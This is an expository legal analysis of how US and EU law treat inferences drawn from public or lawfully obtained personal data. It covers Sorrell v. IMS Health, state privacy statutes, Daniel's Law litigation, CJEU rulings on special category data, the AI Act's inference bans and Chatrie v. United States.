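The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011) is a better precedent for a data company. Pharmacies sold records of which doctor prescribed which drug, without patients' names, to data companies such as IMS Health. Drug manufacturers bought reports based on these records and used them in "detailing", or sending sales representatives to doctors' offices. A representative who knows more about a doctor can make a more effective pitch, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* explains.

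Under Vermont's law, pharmacies could not sell the records or disclose them for marketing without the doctor's consent, and manufacturers could not use them for marketing without it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011). But Vermont still allowed similar information to be used for medical research and for the state's own programme of educating doctors about drugs, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Sorrell v. IMS Health*.

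Six of the nine justices voted to strike the law down. Justice Kennedy found that it burdened speech because of its content and who was speaking. In answer to the state's privacy argument, he was willing to assume that doctors have an interest in keeping their prescribing confidential, but he wrote that a law that blocked only one purpose was "not drawn to serve that interest" (quoted in Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog). Justice Breyer dissented, treating the law as ordinary regulation of business.

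Kennedy also wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", and data companies have quoted the line ever since. But he did not quite decide that a database is speech. Vermont had asked for an exception for data sold as a commodity, which one appeals court had compared to beef jerky. Kennedy thought there was a strong argument against the exception but found no need to rule on it, because Vermont's law singled out marketers.

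He added that a law allowing the sale of such records only in a few well-justified circumstances, as federal medical privacy rules do, would present a different case. A broad privacy law may therefore be safer than a narrow one. If legislators prohibit only the practice that worries them, they seem to be singling out speakers, as Vermont did, and every exemption for researchers or journalists adds slightly to that impression. But if they prohibit much more, they may restrict speech without a good reason.

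### How state laws exempt public information

Most state privacy statutes avoid part of this conflict by excluding "publicly available" information from the personal data they protect. The influence of the free speech cases is clearest in California's exemption. The original Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 exempted government records only if a company used them for a purpose compatible with the government's purpose in keeping them. That condition resembled Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The legislature removed the condition in 2019, after businesses argued that it violated the First Amendment.

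Amendments that took effect in 2023 extended the exemption, which had covered government records, to information that a company reasonably believes the consumer or widely distributed media has made public. They also exempted "lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern", which is almost the wording of the *Daily Mail* test.

Virginia's and Colorado's definitions are similar but not identical. The table shows which information each law leaves unprotected:

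| | Government records | A person's own posts, open to everyone | An open post about her by a friend she told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2020 to 2022 | Exempt | Protected | Protected |
| California, since 2023 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, unless she restricted the audience |
| Virginia | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, unless she restricted the audience |
| Colorado | Exempt | Exempt | Probably protected |

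All three current laws therefore exempt Maria's open posts, whereas the Canadian privacy commissioners refused to treat such posts as publicly available. The difference in the last column comes from Colorado's wording, which covers what "the consumer" has made available and does not mention people she has confided in. This difference matters for predictions based on friends' data, because someone who has published nothing may still have friends who share a lot. None of the three definitions expressly addresses posts that their author later deletes.

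California's definition of public information excludes biometric data that a company collects without the person's knowledge. A face template made secretly from a public photograph is therefore still protected, as it is under Illinois's biometric law.

### California's opinion on inferences

In response to a question from Kevin Kiley, a California legislator, the state's attorney general concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) that when a consumer requests the information a business has collected about her, the business must generally include inferences it has made itself. A related issue is whether such inferences are exempt when their sources are, as a company might expect of its conclusions from Maria's posts and property deed.

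Rob Bonta, the attorney general, began with the statute's definition of personal information. The definition extends to inferences based on "any of the information identified in this subdivision" that help a business to profile someone's tastes, behaviour or abilities. He derived two conditions from this wording:

1. **Source.** The business must have drawn the inference from one of the kinds of information that the subdivision lists. They range from names and purchases to location data, property records and other inferences.
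2. **Purpose.** The business must use the inference to create a profile, which Bonta took to mean predicting some important characteristic of the consumer.

The second condition excludes trivial deductions, such as a customer's nine-digit postcode that a shop works out to deliver a parcel and then deletes. A shop that labels her "married", "homeowner" or "likely voter" has profiled her.

On the first condition, Bonta noted that the list includes many facts found in public records and does not distinguish between public and private sources. A business need not disclose tax rolls or vital records on request, but it would have to disclose an inference it drew from them. Bonta also rejected the argument that a business does not "collect" what it generates itself, because the statute covers information collected *about* a consumer, as distinct from information collected *from* her.

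Even if premise 3 is right that an inference adds only reasoning to lawful inputs, under Bonta's reading an inference drawn from exempt records is protected personal information. If Maria's supermarket has labelled her a probable diabetic, she can ask to see the label. She should also be able to forbid its sale, because the Act lets consumers opt out of the sale of their personal information.

A business could challenge this reading where every input is exempt. It could argue that the list describes kinds of *personal* information, and that the same subdivision says public records are not personal information. On that view, an inference from tax rolls alone would fail the first condition. Bonta's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since the legislature was reacting to Cambridge Analytica, which collected data in order to make inferences. He wrote when the exemption covered only government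 records, though he stated that the coming amendments did not change his conclusions. If he is right, his reasoning should now also apply to inferences from public posts.

Businesses had also objected that disclosing inferences would reveal trade secrets. Bonta distinguished the algorithm, which may well be secret, from its result for one person. Maria can learn that she has the label without learning how the supermarket weighs foot cream against sugar-free sweets. He agreed that the Act does not require anyone to disclose a trade secret, and he left open whether some inferences might qualify. But nobody had given his office a concrete example, and a business that refuses a request must explain why, which takes more than calling the information "proprietary".

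The opinion has several practical limits:

- It is advisory, so courts may give it weight but do not have to follow it.
- The Act does not apply to governments, non-profit organisations or most small businesses.
- Consumers cannot sue a business for refusing to disclose an inference. Apart from certain data breaches, they have to rely on the state to enforce the Act.
- The right to delete covers information collected *from* the consumer. The distinction that helps Maria to see an inference may therefore prevent her from having it erased, although a separate law, the Delete Act of 2023, gives Californians broader rights against data brokers.

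Most importantly, the opinion does not stop a company from making inferences. Maria also has to ask what the supermarket has inferred about her, and she won't think to ask unless she suspects it has profiled her. But the rule is modest from the standpoint of free speech, because it only requires the company to tell her what it has concluded.

### Washington and Colorado

Washington is one of two other states that regulate the making of sensitive inferences. Its My Health My Data Act (2023) protects "consumer health data", including health information that a company derives from non-health data, by algorithm or otherwise. A company needs a consumer's consent to collect or share such data, unless it must do so to provide something she asked for, and her signed authorisation to sell them. Consumers can sue companies that violate the Act. The state's attorney general cites a retailer's pregnancy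 score as an example of protected data, so a programme like Target's would now need the customer's consent in Washington.

Colorado's privacy rules, in force since July 2023, define a "sensitive data inference" as an inference that a company makes from personal data and uses to indicate a trait such as religion, health or sexual orientation. Location records that show a visit to a mosque are not automatically sensitive, but they become so if a company uses them to infer that the visitor is Muslim. The company then normally needs consent. A narrow exception covers inferences about people over 13 that would be obvious to a reasonable consumer, provided that the company deletes them within 24 hours, does not share them and uses them for nothing else.

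Colorado and Washington may treat inferences from public sources differently. Colorado's definition covers inferences drawn from personal data, which excludes publicly available information, so a company that inferred Maria's diabetes entirely from her open posts might escape the rule. The rule would apply if the company also used her receipts. Washington's Act exempts publicly available information too, but an unpublished score is hardly available to the public, even if all its sources are.

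Solove doubts that any law of this kind can work. If a statute protects only openly sensitive data, companies can infer the rest. If it also protects data from which someone could infer a sensitive trait, then almost all data count as sensitive, because nobody knows in advance what an algorithm can find. Colorado partly avoids this dilemma by regulating the inferences that companies actually make, but regulators then have to find out what happens inside a company. The EU's highest court has interpreted European law more broadly, to cover data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly.

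New Jersey bans the sale of sensitive data under a data broker law that took effect in June 2026. Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports that regulators promised that when they enforce the ban, they will consider complaints that the law was unclear.

### Is a prediction speech, conduct or a product?

Whether such laws survive may depend on whether a prediction counts as speech. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argued in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000) that a right to information privacy is a right to have the government stop other people from speaking about you. He would enforce a promise of confidentiality, because the speaker agreed to it. Beyond that, he feared that any argument strong enough to justify suppressing true statements to protect privacy would soon justify suppressing other speech.

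Jane Bambauer extended the argument to the earlier steps of collecting and analysing data. In *Is Data Speech?* (2014), she argued that people cannot speak about what the law prevents them from learning, so courts should apply the First Amendment to laws that aim to stop people from creating knowledge. On this view, Maria's score is a short opinion, "this customer probably has diabetes", and the calculation behind it is research. The state would have to justify each privacy law, though not all of them would be invalid.

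Neil Richards replied to such arguments in *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015). He argued that businesses now do almost everything with information, so if every flow of data were fully protected speech, courts would have to reconsider much of ordinary commercial regulation. He read *Sorrell* as a case about a state that had taken sides against one group of speakers. EPIC's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025), a privacy group's brief in the New Jersey litigation described below, takes a similar view of *Sorrell*.

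In *The Public Information Fallacy* (2019), Woodrow Hartzog pointed out that "public" has no settled meaning in law, so calling information public does not explain why anyone should be free to use it. He and Richards have proposed that companies owe a duty of loyalty to people who trust them with their data, much as doctors and lawyers do. Medical confidentiality forbids a doctor from telling a patient's employer about an illness, but few people think this restriction on speech violates the First Amendment.

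Both sides accept duties that arise from a promise or a relationship. Those duties cover Maria's supermarket, but not obviously a company that scraped her posts or a stranger who runs an agent on her name, because neither has promised her anything.

Treating a sold prediction as a product may help with those cases. Credit reports are the nearest precedent. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court gave reduced First Amendment protection to a credit report that a company had sent to five subscribers, because the report did not concern a public issue. A diabetes score sold to one insurer seems similar. However, the credit report in *Greenmoss* was false, and a company selling an accurate score would have a stronger claim to protection.

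The stages also differ in how much speech they involve. Calculating and keeping a score is close to thinking, and selling it is close to speaking. Refusing to insure Maria because of her score is neither, so a law against that refusal would restrict very little speech. *Sorrell* complicates this division because Vermont's restriction on use also restricted attempts to persuade doctors, whereas a shop that quietly charges Maria more for food is not trying to persuade her of anything.

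### Daniel's Law

The most important recent test of premise 4 concerns home addresses. In 2020 a disgruntled lawyer found the address of Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, online. He went to her house, killed her son Daniel and badly wounded her husband. The state responded with Daniel's Law, which the Third Circuit's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025) describes. The law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers, child-protection investigators and the close relatives who live with them send a company written notice to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted telephone number. A company that is still doing so more than ten business days later owes at least $1,000 for each violation.

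The law applies however the company learned the address, so it covers an address copied from a deed and presumably one that an agent deduced from scattered clues. It conflicts with premises 2 and 4 for a small group of people, since their addresses are often on public record.

Covered people can transfer their claims to someone else, and about 19,000 have transferred theirs to Atlas, a company that sends notices on their behalf and shares any damages with them. A broker that ignored one valid notice from each of them would owe at least $19 million. Atlas and several officers sued dozens of companies, which replied that the law violates the First Amendment.

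New Jersey's Daniel's Law has survived several challenges. In 2024 a federal trial judge held that it restricts speech based on content but satisfies the *Florida Star* test. In June 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025) upheld it against a journalist who had learned that the city's police director was registered to vote in a distant seaside town. The journalist lost even though, according to RCFP's *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick*, a press freedom group's case page, the court considered the story "clearly a matter of public concern". That outcome seems right on the facts, because his story was about the distance, and he could name the town without giving the street and number. In April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026), a federal court also upheld the law as applied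 to a political fundraising company.

The companies' broader challenge is before the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. They concede that protecting officials is a compelling purpose. Their main complaint is that the law appears to make them liable without fault, an objection the Supreme Court also raised in *Florida Star*. In September 2025 Judge Bibas observed that even laws against threats, incitement, obscenity and defamation, which the Constitution does not protect, generally require some guilty state of mind. One possible answer he saw is that an official's address is a clear category that a company can easily recognise. But ten business days may be too few to process thousands of notices, and a cautious company might remove more than the law requires. He asked the New Jersey Supreme Court whether the law requires any fault.

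The state and the plaintiffs both argued that the law requires a particular state of mind for ordinary damages, which would have made the plaintiffs' cases harder to win but the law easier to defend. The New Jersey Supreme Court disagreed in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* in August 2026. The legislature had required recklessness or wilfulness for punitive damages but had set no such requirement for ordinary damages, and in 2022 it had deleted a reference to what "a reasonable person would believe". Justice Pierre-Louis refused to restore a state-of-mind requirement. She accepted that a careful company could miss the deadline because many requests arrived at once, and would still have to pay. She left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit.

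Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* reports that First Amendment experts thought this ruling had probably doomed the law. In September the Third Circuit was still considering the challenge, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version on 27 October 2026. A trial judge had ruled against it in August 2025 because people could claim damages without first notifying the company or proving that it knew anything (Troutman, *West Virginia’s Daniel’s Law Held Facially Unconstitutional*, 2025). Smalley's *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure of public officials’ personal data* (2026) reports that the appeals judges objected to the law's focus on one subject and to the wide range of circumstances in which it made brokers liable.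 More than a dozen other states have similar laws.

New Jersey's law is easier to defend than West Virginia's in one respect, because a company that has received a notice at least knows whose address it must remove. But it is harder to defend in another, because New Jersey deleted the kind of limit found in West Virginia's law, which applied only where a reasonable person would expect the disclosure to expose someone to harassment or harm.

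Laws on inferences would face some of the same objections. The objection about fault is weaker, since a company that calculates diabetes scores can hardly claim not to know that it is handling health information. The objection about content is just as strong, because Washington and Colorado single out subjects such as health or religion. A court that treated a sold score as fully protected speech could require those states to meet the same strict test that West Virginia failed.

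## OT v. Lithuania's ethics commission: inferred data under European law

American companies can challenge a privacy law at home as a restriction on speech, but courts in the European Union treat the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, to be weighed against freedom of expression and other interests. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which several countries fined Clearview. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on how the GDPR treats a fact that nobody has stated but a reader could deduce. The case arose after a Lithuanian director failed to file a form.

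### Public data are still personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, with no exception for public information. A company that uses such data needs one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent, a contract with her, or a legitimate interest that her own interests do not override. It must also collect the data for a stated purpose, avoid later uses incompatible with that purpose, and take no more than it needs. Premise 4, that anyone who lawfully obtains information is free to use and share it, is therefore false as a general statement of European law.

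The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and it tells member states to make exemptions for journalism. The friend with medical training who reads Maria's posts and guesses that she has diabetes breaks no rule. An insurer would need a legal ground to make the same guess about a customer in Dublin, even if its reasoning were no better than the friend's.

The Court had already applied an older data protection directive to public facts in *Google Spain* (2014). In 1998 a newspaper printed notices about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts, and years later a Google search for his name still returned links to them. The Court held that he could ask Google to remove the links from searches for his name, even if the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and kept them online. It reasoned that search results give a "structured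 overview" of a person by joining facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. The U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about Charles Medico's criminal record, but only to decide what the government must release. *Google Spain* imposed a duty on a private company, although the duty does not apply when the public has a strong interest in the information, as it may for a politician.

Article 9 of the GDPR adds a stricter rule for special category data. It prohibits processing data that reveal ethnicity, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. "Processing" covers almost anything a company can do with data, including storing them. The ten exceptions include explicit consent, medical care and data "manifestly made public" by the person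 concerned. Neither a company's legitimate interests nor the need to perform a contract is an exception.

### The name of a partner

*OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (CJEU, 2022) concerned a man, known only as OT, who ran a publicly funded environmental organisation. Lithuania's ethics commission said he had to declare his private interests. The form asked for the name of any spouse or partner, gifts worth more than €150 and transactions above €3,000, and the commission published most of each declaration online. OT did not file one. He argued that publication would harm his privacy and that of anyone he had to name.

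Lithuanian law already barred the commission from publishing "special personal data", which included information about a person's sex life. The legislators evidently did not count a partner's name as such data. The Vilnius court that heard OT's case was less sure, because a partner's name can show that someone lives with a person of the same sex.

The CJEU first held that publishing partners' names and all the larger transactions went further than the fight against corruption required. The commission could check the declarations itself, and a shortage of staff did not justify putting them online. It could also publish a partner's interests by referring only to a "partner", without the name. The Court thought that publishing gifts and outside memberships might be justified, since they are better evidence of a conflict of interest. The CJEU was deciding whether the state should have made the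 information public, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court in *Cox Broadcasting* considered what the press may do with a record the state has already opened.

The Court then held that data fall under Article 9 if they can disclose a person's sexual orientation indirectly, through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". Article 9's wording made this uncertain, because data "revealing" a religion can easily include data from which someone could deduce it, while data "concerning" sexual orientation suggests a more direct link. Read literally, the ban might cover a statement that OT was gay but not the name of his partner. The Court rejected that distinction because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal", even though Article 9 refers to data "concerning" health, and because the purpose of the rule is to give strong protection to information that can do serious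 harm.

The second reason, the argument from purpose, is more convincing than the first, because the definition applies only to health and the GDPR does not define data about sexual orientation. A hostile neighbour who reads a man's name beside his male partner's learns as much as he would from an explicit statement of the man's sexual orientation.

Under this ruling, premise 3, that an inference adds only reasoning to lawful inputs, counts against the people who rely on it. If a reader can infer the orientation from the name with a moment's reasoning, publishing the name in effect discloses the orientation. The Court therefore protected the input, whereas California's attorney general left public records exempt and protected the conclusion a business draws from them.

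The deduction in OT's case was unusually easy, however, because understanding what a partner's name implies doesn't require a statistical model. The Court did not say how likely a conclusion must be. A law firm's blog post, Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, called the interpretation very broad and expected it to significantly affect organisations that process personal data.

### Websites and medicines

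The next case concerned Facebook's practice of recording its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking those visits to their accounts, which Germany's competition authority had objected to in 2019. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that Article 9 applies if such data can reveal a sensitive trait of the user or another person. In some cases, visiting a site may be enough, even if the visitor doesn't order anything or fill in a form.

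The Court added that it does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. A company therefore cannot use the low precision of its inferences as a defence. If it wrongly labels a heterosexual man gay, it cannot argue that it holds no data about his orientation, or that it collected his browsing history only to sell shoes.

Another part of the judgment may matter even more to data brokers. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them when it collects them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. A year of someone's browsing history is likely to contain at least one sensitive item.

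The Court left the German judges to decide whether Facebook's data revealed sensitive traits. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) criticized the Court for giving little guidance on how to decide this. Booking an appointment with a psychiatrist reveals much more about a visitor than reading a newspaper article about depression, though both involve a website about health.

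A later dispute between two German pharmacists concerned how uncertain an inference can be and still count as health data. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), a press release, the owner of the Lindenapotheke had been selling medicines on Amazon since 2017. A competitor sued because customers had not given explicit consent to the use of their health data. The medicines could be sold only by pharmacies but did not require a prescription, so a customer might have bought them for someone else.

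Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who advised the Court, did not think the orders were health data. Fratini and Lo Tauro (2024), two lawyers who reviewed the case, report his view that "hypothetical or imprecise" conclusions should not count. According to Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, Szpunar wanted a certain degree of certainty, and buying a medicine does not necessarily show that the buyer is ill. Many people, for example, keep painkillers at home for months before anyone needs them.

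The CJEU (2024) disagreed with Szpunar. It held that an order counts as health data because it links a named person to a product and the conditions it treats, even if the product is only probably for the customer. If it is for someone else, the seller might be able to identify that person too, for instance from the delivery address. The Court also refused to distinguish between types of medicine. Sellers and judges therefore do not have to decide whether hay fever tablets reveal more than cough syrup, but sellers need explicit consent for purchases that few customers would consider secret.

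The judgment does not settle how European law would treat Maria's receipts if she shopped in Dublin. Her supermarket could argue that the ruling covers only pharmacies, since sugar-free sweets and foot cream are not medicines with a stated therapeutic use. But the Court's general test is only whether data can reveal someone's health through deduction, and a supermarket that has labelled her a probable diabetic has shown that her receipts can do so.

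### What people have made public themselves

Article 9's ban does not apply to data that a person has "manifestly made public". This exception resembles premise 2, that exposed information carries no privacy interest. In the Facebook case, the CJEU read the exception strictly, requiring that the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to open the data to everyone. Visiting a website does not meet this test. Clicking a "Like" or "Share" button meets it only if the person has already made an informed choice, for example through her settings, to let an unlimited number of people see the data.

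Under the Court's test, a user who never noticed a default setting, such as the one that once made Likes public, would not have made a clear choice. The exception also covers only what people publish about themselves, so a man's friends cannot make his sexual orientation public for him. A company that infers a sensitive trait from friends' profiles therefore cannot rely on the exception, even if the friends lawfully made those profiles public.

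The case of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, raised a different question because he had spoken publicly about his sexuality. He mentioned his homosexuality at a panel discussion that people could get tickets to while seats were available. The event was streamed and later published as a podcast and a video, according to the judgment as quoted by datenrecht.ch, a site on data law. Meanwhile, Meta was collecting data about him elsewhere. 5 Essex Chambers' *Maximilian Schrems v Meta* (2024) notes that some of the outside websites carrying Meta's plug-ins were aimed at gay users.

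In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU thought that Schrems might well have made his sexual orientation public, and left it to the Austrian courts to check. If he had, companies could process his statement about it, subject to the GDPR's other rules. But the statement did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation, gathered from third-party websites and apps, to show him personalised advertising.

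This protection matters even though Meta could learn that Schrems was gay by watching the video, because records of website visits can show much more than his orientation, including when he visited a site and what he looked at there. Nissenbaum's theory explains the result well. Schrems told an audience one fact about himself in a discussion, which is a different flow of information from a company's record of his browsing. American tort law took the opposite approach in the case of the man who helped save President Ford.

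The judgment also limits the use of personal data even when none of it is sensitive. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, a social network may not combine and analyse everything it has obtained about a person for advertising "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data".

### The objection that everything is sensitive

The Court's rule is open to Solove's objection that almost all data can reveal something sensitive. A surname may suggest ethnic origin, a food order may suggest religion, and a photograph of someone in glasses shows that they have poor eyesight.

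Suppose that 5% of the men on a social network are gay, and that 2% of gay men but only 1% of other men like a certain band. A man who likes the band has about a 9.5% chance of being gay, up from 5%. Guessing from the Like that he is gay would usually be wrong, but it would still be a deduction, and accuracy is irrelevant under the Court's rule. Taken literally, the rule would forbid the network to store the Like unless the man gave explicit consent or another exception applied.

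Such a broad rule could reduce protection in practice. If every shop has to ask for explicit consent, customers will learn to click "yes" without reading, even when the request concerns their medical records. The rule can also hinder efforts to prevent discrimination. A bank cannot easily test whether its lending software treats an ethnic minority unfairly unless it knows, or can estimate, which applicants belong to that minority. EU lawmakers acknowledged this problem in the AI Act, which makes a narrow exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems.

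None of the Court's cases required such a literal reading. A partner's name, a visit to a website about a sensitive subject and an order for medicine are all obviously connected to the trait, even if the conclusion is uncertain. In the Facebook case, the Court told the German judges to check whether the data "actually" allowed a sensitive trait to be revealed. A later judgment could use that word to exclude a band with a slight following among gay men. But the Court has not drawn that line, and it has few ways to do so because it refuses to consider accuracy or purpose.

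### Solove's alternative: harm and risk

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove argues that lawmakers should stop relying on lists of sensitive data and instead regulate uses of data according to the harm and risk they create. A postcode is harmless when a shop uses it to deliver a sofa, but it becomes a proxy for race when a lender uses it to turn down applicants from a mostly Black neighbourhood. A law based on harm would treat these uses differently without deciding whether postcodes are sensitive. Maryland's ban on using personal data to price food takes this approach.

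In an October 2026 essay, Solove also criticizes consent, because inferences go beyond anything a privacy notice disclosed. Solow-Niederman made a similar point about laws built on individual control in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022). She stressed that companies can draw on many people's data at once, as Target did with its baby registry.

The essay describes the GDPR as an opt-in law, which makes consent sound more central than it is. Consent is only one of the six legal grounds for processing data, and the Court's limit on combining data for advertising shows that the law also protects people in other ways. The description fits special category data better, because explicit consent is often the only exception a commercial company can realistically use. Solove's criticism is fairly strong for this kind of data, because the CJEU protects people from uncertain inferences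 mainly by having them consent to something they cannot foresee.

A law based only on harm would have its own weaknesses. The company that profits from the data would usually be the one predicting the harm. Injuries from inference are also often hidden or delayed. An employee may never learn why her manager stopped promoting her. A law that lists sensitive traits, by contrast, also protects people when their data passes to a new user. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded religion for ordinary administrative purposes, and the German occupiers later used them to find Jews. An assessment of the original use would probably have found little risk.

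Solove can reply that the lists omit data that do great harm. Article 9 does not cover debts or home addresses, and Amy Boyer's killer found her through her work address. The GDPR already partly combines the two approaches, since it requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. Tech Policy Press' *AI, Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* goes further and proposes regulating a model's capacity to make sensitive inferences, partly through enforceable impact assessments. That would be hard to apply to a general language model, which learns to guess an author's age and city from the same text from which it learns to write.

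### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law gave people much more control over the data they provide than over what companies conclude from that data. They wanted the law to examine the conclusions too. In a 2014 case about residence permits, for example, the CJEU had held that the facts about an applicant in his file were personal data but the legal analysis was not. Three years later, in *Nowak*, it accepted that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, but said the candidate could not use the right to correct inaccurate data to change wrong answers after the exam.

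They proposed a new duty for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain three things:

1. Why these data are an acceptable basis for the inference.
2. Why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision in question.
3. Whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

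The person could then challenge an inference she considered unreasonable. An employer that wanted to use a tool like hiQ's Keeper would fail the third requirement if it could not say how often the predictions were right. Even with excellent accuracy figures, it would have to explain under the first two requirements why a new course on Maria's profile should affect her promotion. The proposal therefore addresses the concern, raised by the Dutch birth predictions, that a more accurate model can be just as unfair.

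Businesses might object that an insurer or lender cannot justify every correlation in its model. But a company that cannot explain why a fact is relevant to a loan has a poor case for refusing the loan because of it. A more serious objection is that an explanation could reveal trade secrets, though a regulator could examine the method in confidence. The word "acceptable" is also a difficulty, because reasonable people disagree about whether a car insurer should consider a driver's age or postcode, and the proposal would leave that disagreement to regulators and judges.

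Rights that people must exercise themselves also have limited reach. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* endorses the view that opt-out and deletion rights fail against data brokers because the law has given individuals an impossible task. A right to challenge inferences would have the same problem on its own. The duty to justify an inference in advance is more useful, since it applies even if Maria never hears about her score.

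Later judgments have moved some way towards the proposal. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders rely on it heavily, so the scoring agency cannot shift responsibility to them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data, and that a court or regulator would have to weigh any trade secrets against that right. Neither judgment requires a company to show in advance that its inference is reasonable.

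### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a set of proposed changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. A draft leaked earlier that month would have overturned much of the OT judgment. It limited most of Article 9 to data that *directly* reveal a sensitive trait, so data from which a trait could only be deduced would have lost special protection. Genetic and biometric data would have kept it.

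The table compares four tests, applied to Maria's receipts as if she shopped in the EU or Colorado:

| Test | The shop only stores her receipts | The shop labels her a probable diabetic |
|---|---|---|
| CJEU | Possibly special | Special |
| Szpunar | Probably not special | Special if the label is fairly certain |
| Colorado | Not sensitive | Sensitive |
| Leaked draft | Not special | Unclear |

The last entry is the most important. Its label states a health condition directly, but the shop inferred that condition. A company would have had strong reason to argue that the leaked wording excluded such labels. If that argument had succeeded, companies that infer traits would have had lighter duties than those that ask about them. Colorado's test avoids this result and still leaves the shop free to keep ordinary receipts, so it better answers the objection that everything is sensitive.

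The Commission dropped the change to the definition before publishing its proposal, but two other amendments would still affect inferred data. Under one, whether information counts as personal data would depend on who holds it. Information would not be personal data for a company that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if someone else could identify them. A broker that attaches labels such as "expecting a baby" to advertising IDs might then claim that the labels are not personal data for it, though a customer with a table matching the IDs to names could identify everyone labelled.

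The other amendment would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in AI systems despite efforts to keep them out. Developers would have to remove such data when they found them. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to prevent the data from influencing the system's output or reaching other people. The exception is meant for sensitive data left in training data and does not appear to let companies infer sensitive traits on purpose.

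The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the amendments. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion urging both to reject the new definition of personal data.

### Two bans in the AI Act

Besides untargeted face scraping, the AI Act prohibits two kinds of inference. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

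The first covers systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Neither consent nor accuracy is a defence. A regulator could stop a company from selling Wang and Kosinski's model in the EU without settling whether it detected facial features or just glasses and camera angles.

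The ban depends on both the data used and the attribute inferred. It does not cover a model that predicts sexual orientation from Facebook Likes, although Kosinski and colleagues reported a higher AUC for Likes than Wang and Kosinski did for a single photograph. Health is not on the list of attributes, so the ban does not prohibit systems that look for signs of illness in a face, which leaves room for medical uses. The GDPR still applies in both cases.

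The second ban forbids using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit an offence if the prediction rests *solely* on profiling or on an assessment of personality. Software that marks a man as a likely burglar because of his age, neighbourhood and debts is therefore illegal, even if men like him commit more burglaries. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on their actual behaviour.

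The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Act expressly allows systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Police could also argue that a score is not based solely on profiling because it includes an old conviction. The ban targets predictions about individuals, so police can generally still predict which streets will have burglaries and watch everyone who lives there.

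## Carpenter and Chatrie: when collected records become a search

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, is the main constitutional limit on how police in the United States gather information. It restricts only the government and those acting for it, so it does not stop a supermarket or a data broker from profiling Maria. Police who search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a judge or magistrate. To get one, they must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence, and say precisely what they want to search. But if officers obtain information in a way that does not count as a "search" under the Amendment, it does not require them to have a warrant or a reason.

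The U.S. Supreme Court's latest major ruling on what counts as a search is *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. The Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained two hours of a man's location records from Google. The decision narrows two older rules, one that removes protection from information a person gives to a company and another that removes it from what a person does in public view. These rules resemble premises 1 and 2 of the argument from public availability.

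### Phone booths, banks and public roads

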